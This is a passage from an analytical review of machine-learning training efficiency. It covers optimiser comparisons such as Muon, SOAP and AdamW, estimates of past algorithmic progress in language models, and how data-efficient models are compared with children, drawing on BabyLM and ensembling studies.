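Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2 per cent change in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent change in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a real speedup or create a false one. The researchers derived rules for how each optimiser's learning rate and weight decay should change as the network gets wider. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4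 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings in a way that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size. At 1.2 billion parameters, the Stanford team ran a full search to check its predicted settings only for AdamW, so its Muon runs may have been less well tuned.

The Stanford group's follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that the decline isn't inevitable. It introduced Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of leaving weight decay to control it. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was only about 10 per cent faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 per cent faster, and the gap grew with longer training. In a run with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball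 finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both by hand.

The ranking of optimisers also depends on batch size. Optimisers that average away noise do well with small batches, while matrix-based optimisers have more of an advantage with large ones. Another benchmark, by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in its most heavily tuned experiments and ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens and ranked Muon above Mars.

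Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA tested much larger batches and models. They trained a network with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss with batches of 50 million tokens than AdamW did with batches of 25 million. The model trained with Muon averaged 63.5 per cent on coding questions, compared with 59.0 for the one trained with AdamW, but the AdamW model did better in mathematics, 84.0 to 80.8. The team matched the size of the two optimisers' updates instead of fully tuning each one, and did not estimate a single speedup factor. Still, these runs are evidence against the prediction that Muon's advantage would disappear by 7 billion parameters.

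That prediction also relied on fitting a separate curve to each optimiser's results. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* that such fits are unstable, because very different constants can fit the same small runs almost equally well. They instead used one formula for all the optimisers:

loss = *A* / (ρ_N × *N*)^α + *B* / (ρ_D × *D*)^β + *E*

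*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became. The researchers fitted *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β to AdamW's results, then fitted only the two multipliers, ρ_N and ρ_D, for each other optimiser. This more than halved the error when they used models below 1 billion parameters to predict the loss at 1.5 billion. With Muon, each token was as useful as 1.41 tokens with AdamW in one family of models, and 2.08 in another family trained on different text. With SOAP, the figures were 1.75 and 2.57. The optimisers made little difference to how well the models used their parameters.

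Training length can also change the ranking. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (September 2026), Everett and Qiu trained models with 51 million to 253 million parameters on up to 256 times the Chinchilla amount of data. They tuned the learning rate separately for each training length. Across most of the range, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many as SOAP.

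Another optimiser, ADANA, a version of Adam that averages gradients over a growing stretch of the past, became more useful as training got longer. At twice the Chinchilla amount of data, it needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as Muon, but it overtook Muon in the longest runs. Each tenfold increase in training length multiplied its advantage over AdamW by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. If that continued, ADANA would be a scale-dependent improvement. Everett and Qiu are less sure that it would keep improving relative to Muon, because the evidence comes largely from their longest runs.

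Developers of some of the largest open models have already switched to Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the makers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 use it too. Their choice suggests that Muon is worth using at scale, but it doesn't show how much compute they saved.

### Fewer tokens can still take more time

Most of these figures measure tokens and leave out the optimiser's own computation. In Muon, five rounds of Newton–Schulz on a square weight matrix with *n* rows take about 30*n*³ operations per step. Processing a batch of *B* tokens with the same matrix takes about 6*n*²*B* operations, so Muon adds a fraction 5*n*/*B* to that computation. This is less than 0.1 per cent when *n* is 4,096 and the batch is 25 million tokens, but 47 per cent when *n* is 384 and the batch is 4,096 tokens.

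Akhtar and colleagues used the smaller of these settings on a single graphics chip, with models of 18 million and 34 million parameters. Muon beat AdamW in every run when both trained on the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead on language when both trained for the same time, because Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time. Larger models add a further delay, since chips that each hold part of a matrix must exchange data before Muon can process the whole matrix. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied image generators with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Muon ended with a lower loss, but AdamW reached the intermediate losses in less time at all four sizes.

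SOAP's overhead is larger. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (Yu, Heo and colleagues, 2026) timed how long each optimiser took to reach AdamW's final loss on a model with 760 million parameters. AdamW took 10.55 hours, Muon 11.12 and SOAP 22.66. SOAP also needed about 4.5 times as much memory as AdamW for its running averages and tables. FOAM, the paper's simplified version of SOAP, halved this memory and took 10.53 hours.

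These timings probably understate the newer optimisers' gains. Every run followed the same schedule, in which the learning rate falls toward the end and the loss drops with it. Muon and SOAP passed AdamW's final loss before their own schedules ended, so they might have reached it sooner on a shorter schedule. The gains also depend on implementation. When Volkova and colleagues fitted their formula to running time instead of tokens, SOAP still had an advantage of 1.44, while Muon's fell to 1.01, though Muon then appeared to use its parameters better.

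### A nearly ideal second-order method

Muon and SOAP use only rough estimates of curvature. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how much a far better estimate would help, on models with up to 150 million parameters. They used the Gauss–Newton method, a relative of Newton's method that is safer on neural networks. A network's loss can curve downward in some directions, and there Newton's method may step uphill. The Gauss–Newton method avoids this by treating the network's outputs as if they changed in straight lines with the parameters, while keeping the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs:

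new parameters = old parameters − *G*⁻¹ × gradient, where *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*

*J* holds the rate at which each output changes with each parameter, and *H* is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. With 150 million parameters, *G* would have more than 20 quadrillion entries, so the researchers never built it. Instead, they used Muon to approximately minimise the simplified loss that the Gauss–Newton step minimises. They then tried several step lengths in the resulting direction and took the best.

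Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. SOAP needed 292 steps, or 5.4 times as many, and Muon needed about 16 times as many as Gauss–Newton. To find the fewest steps each optimiser needed, the researchers used batches so large that larger ones would hardly help. The batches had 240 million tokens for Gauss–Newton and SOAP, and 40 million for Muon and AdamW.

This does not mean training took 5.4 times less compute. The 54 steps processed about 13 billion tokens, more than four times the Chinchilla amount for a model of this size. Each step also contained about 1,800 smaller Muon steps at the batch size the researchers used inside the method. They describe their implementation as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training.

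In a separate test, each optimiser had 3 billion training tokens. Gauss–Newton and SOAP performed about equally well with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss–Newton did better only with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW's loss stayed above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of data when it used batches of 1.2 million tokens.

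In McCandlish and colleagues' terms, the better curvature estimate greatly reduced the minimum number of steps, but there is no sign that it reduced the minimum number of examples. The experiment could hardly have shown a large reduction in data, because the Muon steps inside the method work on an approximation of the loss. The researchers therefore treat ordinary Muon with the same small batches as the best result their method could achieve. A version of the method that added little compute would mainly help a developer with many chips finish a run sooner.

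A version that ignored all interactions between layers still needed only 78 steps, so most of the extra steps existing optimisers take come from poor estimates of curvature within each layer. A practical optimiser could improve those estimates without tracking the whole network. Including finer details of the loss function's shape made almost no difference.

But at ordinary batch sizes, better estimates may add little. Yu and colleagues measured how closely each optimiser's preconditioner matches the Gauss–Newton matrix in a model with 124 million parameters. SOAP's match was about twice as close as Muon's and six times as close as Adam's. Yet the final loss was 3.370 for AdamW, 3.313 for Muon and 3.305 for SOAP, so Muon achieved most of SOAP's improvement over AdamW.

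### The gains in orders of magnitude

| Study | Comparison | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Muon and AdamW, tokens, 1.2 billion parameters | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Muon, SOAP or Shampoo and AdamW, compute without optimiser overhead | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Everett and Qiu | Muon and AdamW, tokens | 1.4–1.7 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Moonshot AI | Muon and AdamW, compute | 2 | 0.30 |
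| Volkova and colleagues | SOAP and AdamW, tokens | 1.75–2.57 | 0.24–0.41 |
| Abreu and colleagues | Gauss–Newton and SOAP, steps only | 5.4 | 0.73 |

Replacing AdamW with the best current alternative therefore reduces the tokens needed by a factor of perhaps 1.4 to 2 (0.15 to 0.3 orders of magnitude), and usually reduces training time by less. Developers who already use Muon have most of this gain, so they have little left to gain from switching. Making training a thousand times more efficient would take more than 20 successive 1.4-fold gains.

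These experiments don't establish an upper limit, since they cover only optimisers people have already thought of, mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones. Some advantages may also grow with training length. If ADANA's trend held over a thousandfold increase in length, its advantage over AdamW would grow by a factor of about 3 to 4. But unless someone finds a very different kind of rule, savings of several orders of magnitude would have to come mainly from other improvements, such as to architecture and data.

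## How much of past progress came from better algorithms?

The best new optimisers cut training compute by a factor of about two, but estimates of the efficiency gain from the whole training recipe reach factors of tens of thousands. Much of the difference seems to come from better training data and from a single change of architecture, whose advantage grew as developers bought more compute.

### The headline estimates

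The first widely quoted measurement concerned image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as much arithmetic per pass.

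The figure of 44 depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed to label 60 per cent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every three weeks.

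Nobody trained a language model from 2014 with enough compute to match a modern one, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied on statistics. They collected results on standard texts for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, then fitted a formula in which parameters and data become more useful every year:

loss = *A* / (*N* × e^(*at*))^α + *B* / (*D* × e^(*bt*))^β

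*N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and *t* is the time in years since a fixed date. The rates *a* and *b* measure how fast the recipe improves. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000.

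No newer model in the data matched an older one while using 22,000 times less compute, or even 10,000 times less. The formula also assumes that a year of progress helps small and large models by the same factor, which Ho and colleagues warned might be wrong.

### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Replacing AdamW with SGD multiplied the compute needed by 1.67. Early transformers rescaled the numbers flowing through the network after each layer instead of before it, and returning to that method multiplied the compute by 1.87. An older way of marking each token's position multiplied it by 1.44, and an older activation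 function (the formula a neuron applies to its total input) multiplied it by 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

Multiplying these factors overstates the total. The team also built a "retro" transformer with four old components at once. The individual results implied that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They explain the gap by saying that components from the same period suit each other, so an old part does more harm in a new network than in an old one.

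They found the same pattern with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. LSTMs were the leading type of language model before 2017. The individual gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They then multiplied 7.9 by estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

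### How one invention can look like yearly progress

The missing factor may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and took 1.9 as the lowest loss any model could reach. The loss above that level fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for LSTMs, compute^−0.089 for retro transformers and compute^−0.093 for modern ones. When a retro transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times as much, to match the reduction in loss. The retro transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute.

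Suppose a developer adopts the retro transformer and then changes nothing except the amount of compute, which rises tenfold every two years. The fitted curves give these results:

| Year | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute needed to match it (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 60 |
| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 6 | 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ | 600 |

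The developer's algorithms improve by about 46 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, even though nobody has invented anything since year 0, and not at all when measured against the first transformer. Researchers doing a statistical study could easily mistake this growth for a stream of new ideas. In principle, they could tell the difference by comparing models of different sizes from the same year, but compute and time rose together so closely in the historical data that their effects are hard to separate.

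Correcting how developers chose model size also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a hundredfold increase in compute meant about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. They derived the rule from small models and left some parameters out of the count. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this case. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the old rule takes about 1.2 times as much compute as needed at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 times as much at 10²³. It is unclear how many developers followed the rule.

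For 2023 the team assumes a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers of the size Kaplan recommended gives a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two make up 88 per cent of the total in orders of magnitude. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

### A long extrapolation

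The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures rely on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 with a gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller, and 35,860 with one 25 per cent larger. An earlier version of the paper, which went up to 10²³ FLOP, put the total above 20,000. Researchers have spent far less effort on scaling up LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The difference in slope is probably real, though, since an earlier study of speech models found one too.

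Other gains may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. The advantage is a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰ in the other. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2. Forethought also used Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures to calculate the gain from 2017 to 2025 if nobody had trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would have been a factor of 155 instead of 21,400, and almost all of it would have come from the transformer.

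### A statistical correction

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found another problem with the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, but some are ahead and may use more or less data as a result. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the fit understates how much data helps and attributes too much progress to better algorithms. If they use more data, the error is reversed. In one set of simulations, algorithms improved by 45 per cent a year, but the estimated rate was 93 per cent when better algorithms went with less data and 16.5 per cent when they went with more.

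Some evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent β, which measures how fast the loss falls as data increase, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. They divide the yearly effect by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so Whitfill concludes on a first pass that they overstated the rate about ninefold.

That factor of nine divides the growth rate. Because growth compounds, a ninth of the rate over the same period reduces the total gain from 22,000 to only about 3, whereas dividing the total by nine would leave about 2,400. A gain as small as 3 is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which the modern transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 even at a tiny scale. The first-pass correction is therefore probably too large, and Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

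### Better data

Ho and colleagues also couldn't tell whether models were learning more from the same text or developers were choosing better text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data account for most of the recent gains. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but scores far higher on tests. Llama 2 was trained mainly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it similar to the test questions. Millidge bases this claim on experience in the field, admits that the evidence is thin, and suggests testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new datasets with the same compute.

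A year later, Patel and Han (2026) did this in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public dataset. They started with GPT-2's recipe and a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and ended with a 2025 recipe and a heavily filtered web crawl. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, the newest data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which would have been 44.

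The balance could be different in the largest models. Filtering helps small models more because they have little capacity to waste on low-quality text. Strict filtering may also leave too little text for a long run. Many recipe changes mainly keep very large runs from failing, so they bring no benefit in an experiment that would have run smoothly without them. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate.

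Better data can't simply account for the gap in the 22,000-fold estimate either. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. Training on exam-style questions should improve exam scores much more than it improves that loss.

### Estimates from recent models

Estimates based on test scores tend to give higher rates of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year. That figure depends on how much capability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same, and the paper had suitable data on this for only three families of Llama models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold yearly fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one. Statistical error widens the range to factors of 1 to 50.

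MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives the highest estimate. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach a given score. Across score levels, that compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

This rate measures how quickly later developers match a capability that someone has already reached, and they can use shortcuts such as distillation, which is training a small model on a larger model's outputs. Counts of the small model's training compute usually leave out the larger model's compute. As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the compute, but Alibaba had trained it partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models.

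Critics objected that the results vary too much to trust, from about 2-fold a year at one score level to 30,000-fold at another. They also pointed out that xAI used an unusually large amount of compute for Grok 3, which makes the models that later matched it look efficient. Newer models may be better prepared for the tests, and reasoning models shift some of their computation from training to use. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

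Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, now also favours a higher rate than its estimate of roughly threefold a year. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The estimate covers data and post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant) as well as algorithms. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain so much. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later recipe about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data, distillation and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the difference, but isn't sure they are large enough to account for all of it.

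### Tests on a fixed task

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids many of these problems. Since May 2024, participants have competed to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using a fixed dataset and eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start to just under 3 minutes by January 2025, about 15 times faster. Over the next nine months it fell only to about 2.3 minutes, and the later improvements tended to be smaller and to need more code.

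The contest measures time, so some of the gain has nothing to do with learning. A new version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, made the run 9 per cent faster by itself. The 15-fold gain is also partly due to how much room for improvement the first version left.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that OpenAI's 2019 training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a 600-fold drop in cost over seven years, or a halving about every nine months, which looks similar to Ho and colleagues' trend.

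But much of the drop comes from cheaper hardware. Training GPT-2 took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips a week, and training nanochat takes eight H100s three hours. If every chip ran at its rated speed (about 123 trillion operations a second for the TPU and 990 trillion for the H100), the number of operations fell by a factor of about 28. The remaining factor of 21 comes from the lower price of each operation. Some of the 28-fold reduction comes from better data, since GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit and nanochat is trained on selected educational text. The 28-fold reduction is in the same range as Patel and Han's 15-fold gain, and far below the several hundredfold reduction we would see if the compute needed had halved every eight months for six or seven years.

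### Quick ceilings or a long search

Byrnes also estimates a modest gain. Excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, he credits changes to the core learning algorithm with perhaps a tenfold improvement since 2018. Fitting the software to the hardware can make it up to 20 times as efficient as a careless first version, but these gains are limited because no chip can run above 100 per cent of its capacity. Byrnes therefore doubts a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency grows about fourfold a year, which would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Amodei, though, may have meant only the current rate.

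Byrnes uses this history to compare two views of machine-learning research. The first, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that people who take up an approach soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. The second is that an approach can still be made orders of magnitude more efficient, through many separate improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes leans towards the first view and thinks the history of language models supports it, though not strongly. Byrnes states that view with an exception for paradigm shifts, in which researchers replace one approach with another.

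For small models and a fixed approach, the experiments mostly agree with Byrnes. Replacing four of the transformer's components raised efficiency by a factor of 1.33, six years of public recipes raised it by a factor of 3.7, and progress in the speedrun slowed sharply after eight months. But Gundlach and colleagues included no innovations after 2023 and ablated only a handful of components, while recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI contain dozens of changes they didn't test. Some of these changes may help only in large models or with long inputs.

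Slow gains within one approach are also poor evidence about how much a different approach could save. In 2015 Klaus Greff and colleagues compared eight variants of the LSTM and found that none was much better than the standard design. The transformer appeared two years later, so a forecaster who had concluded from this result that language models were close to their limit would have been badly wrong, even though that was roughly true of LSTMs.

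An improvement whose advantage grows with compute can be hard to recognise at first. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the retro transformer's advantage is about 60 at 10¹⁸ FLOP but 6 or 7 at 10¹⁵. A method that improves faster with compute but starts out worse could lose to existing methods in every experiment that most researchers have the compute to run. The past rate of discovery therefore depended on how much compute people had for testing ideas, as well as on how many good ideas there were to find.

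Forethought points out that this could change a forecast in either direction. Progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline figures, so it may stay slow if compute stops growing. But if larger experiments reveal improvements that small ones can't, the gains people found with 10¹⁸ FLOP are weak evidence of what they could find with 10²⁷.

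## Could models learn as much from far less data?

Most efficiency gains so far have saved compute. There may be much more room to save data, because people learn to talk, reason and pick up new tasks from a tiny fraction of the amount of text used to train a large language model.

### Words and tokens

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates how many words people hear and read as they grow up. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month. A keen reader adds about 10 million words a year, which brings the total by age 20 to as much as 400 million. Someone who hears a tenth as much talk and reads little would reach about 30 million. The blog Educating Silicon puts the figure for an avid reader at 100 to 200 million.

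Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, but Moonshot reports training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 12 trillion words, or 29,000 times Frank's upper figure and 390,000 times the lower one (4.5 to 5.6 orders of magnitude). Frank's own estimate of the gap was three to five orders of magnitude, based on older models trained on much less text.

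This ratio doesn't measure the room for improvement, because Kimi K2 and a 20-year-old differ in their abilities, in what they take in besides text, and in what they start with.

### Senses, evolution and breadth of knowledge

People take in sights, sounds and touch as well as words. A forum post, *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, estimated that a 30-year-old has taken in about 31,700 trillion tokens' worth of data, compared with 1 trillion for GPT-4. A commenter replied that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve. If 99.9 per cent of the total is lost, about 32 trillion tokens' worth remains, roughly twice Kimi K2's training text. Much of that is repetition that teaches almost nothing, such as another look at a bedroom wall. People born blind also learn to talk and reason, so a huge visual intake can't be essential.

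Evolution may have done some of the learning in advance. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum argues that people "start out intelligent at simple things" and build on that. Some researchers think infants are born with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events. If so, a child is more like a model that has already been trained for a long time than a network with random weights.

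The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could pass on this way. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, which is less than 800 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them. It has room for a wiring plan, learning rules and some instincts, but it can't list the strength of each connection the way a file of weights does.

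A small amount of prior knowledge can still save a lot of data. In the sparse parity puzzle with 1,000 bits and ten secret positions, naming the positions takes only 78 bits. Knowing them from the start would save sign SGD about 10²⁷ examples, but it would save an ideal learner only about 78, because each label provides at most one bit. A few megabytes of well-chosen structure in the genome could therefore account for a large part of the human advantage.

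Even so, the evolution objection mostly changes where the room for improvement is. A compact starting point that speeds up learning is part of the training recipe, and developers could in principle write one into a program, as they already do with a network's architecture. But they would first have to find one, and evolution had an enormous number of lifetimes to do so.

One attempt to supply such a starting point is to train a network on artificial patterns before any text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nested brackets and with grids of symbols that change according to hidden rules. The extra training lowered the loss when only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text followed, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. When the artificial data and the text had to share a fixed compute budget, spending it all on text always gave a loss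 at least as low, even when the same text had to be repeated many times. The networks also lost most of what they had learned from the patterns once they were trained on text. These patterns are a crude substitute for evolution, so the results are only weak evidence about what a better starting point could do.

There is also some evidence that children need less built-in knowledge than the objection supposes. Scientific American reported on a simple model trained on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera worn on one child's head. The model learned to match some nouns to images without any built-in assumptions about language, though this is only a small part of what a toddler learns.

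Breadth of knowledge is a third difference. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues estimated that teenagers acquire up to about 1,000 bits of information about their language a day, most of it word meanings, UPI reported. At that rate, a person would acquire about a megabyte over 20 years, while Kimi K2's training text takes up around 60 terabytes. But users expect a model to answer questions about law, medicine and programming, often in several languages. If a fact appears in only one document, even a perfect learner has to read that document. Some of the gap comes from asking models to know more, but we can't tell how much from the word counts alone.

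### Training on a person's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, makes the comparison between models and children fairer by limiting entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025 it has also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the text, because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same limits for the 2026 edition. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that these limits don't restrict compute per word.

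*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the challenge's models were about as good as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. All of them scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. Another paper at the workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. The models also couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in their input. Earlier research found that the circuits for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

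Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude from the first challenge that a human-sized dataset is enough to learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's. So most of the gap in grammar seems to close without trillions of tokens, but the gap in flexible learning remains. Breadth of knowledge can't explain this gap, since a child can learn a new board game without knowing anything about law.

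Progress from year to year is uneven. In the 100-million-word track, none of the 2025 entries beat the baseline, the previous year's winning design. The best version of that design averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry and 55.4 for a plain GPT-2 network. In the 10-million-word track, the best new entry beat the baseline by one point. The most successful methods changed the architecture or the training objective, and in both tracks a model's score had little relation to the compute used to train it.

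The challenge also tested whether images or conversation would help. The only entry in the image track scored below the baselines. In the interaction track, a larger model graded stories written by the winning team's model, which averaged only 54.4 on the language tasks. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a theory that children's advantage comes from how they learn from information rather than how much they receive. These entries are weak evidence against the theory, because a grade for a story is very different from a parent's reply, and the image track used pictures that another network had already processed.

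### Repetition, ensembles and distillation

Without BabyLM's limit on repetition, a developer can use far more compute on the same text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to about four passes is nearly as useful as training on fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes falls quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested how much more a better training recipe could get from 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because the larger model memorised the text.

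The researchers first increased weight decay to up to 30 times its usual value, which makes memorising harder. Larger models then outperformed smaller ones again, and the fitted curve approached a loss of 3.43 as size increased, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary model. Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average makes fewer errors. They estimated that unlimited models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17.

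The ordinary recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to match the first of these limits and 5.17 times as much to match the second. Those figures rely on extrapolation. Among the models the team actually trained, the best single model was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the ordinary recipe, and an ensemble of five was 3.75 times as data-efficient.

Running several models for every prediction takes a lot of compute, so the team also used distillation. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single small model on the result. This model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. Distilling one model into a new model of the same size also helped, even though this added no new information about the world. The original data therefore contained more information than one ordinary training run had extracted.

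In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a standard run on 73 billion, which the paper reports as a 17.5-fold gain. Part of this gain probably comes from poor settings in the standard run. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches raised the average score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent before any repetition or ensembling.

Changing the training objective is another way to get more from repeated text. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, so each pass through the same text presents a different problem. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that autoregressive models did better at first but began to overfit with more passes, while diffusion models kept improving. *What Makes Diffusion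 Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced most of this advantage to the random hiding of tokens. Autoregressive models trained with similar random noise and stronger weight decay did as well or better, so the gain doesn't depend on diffusion itself.

### The Slowrun

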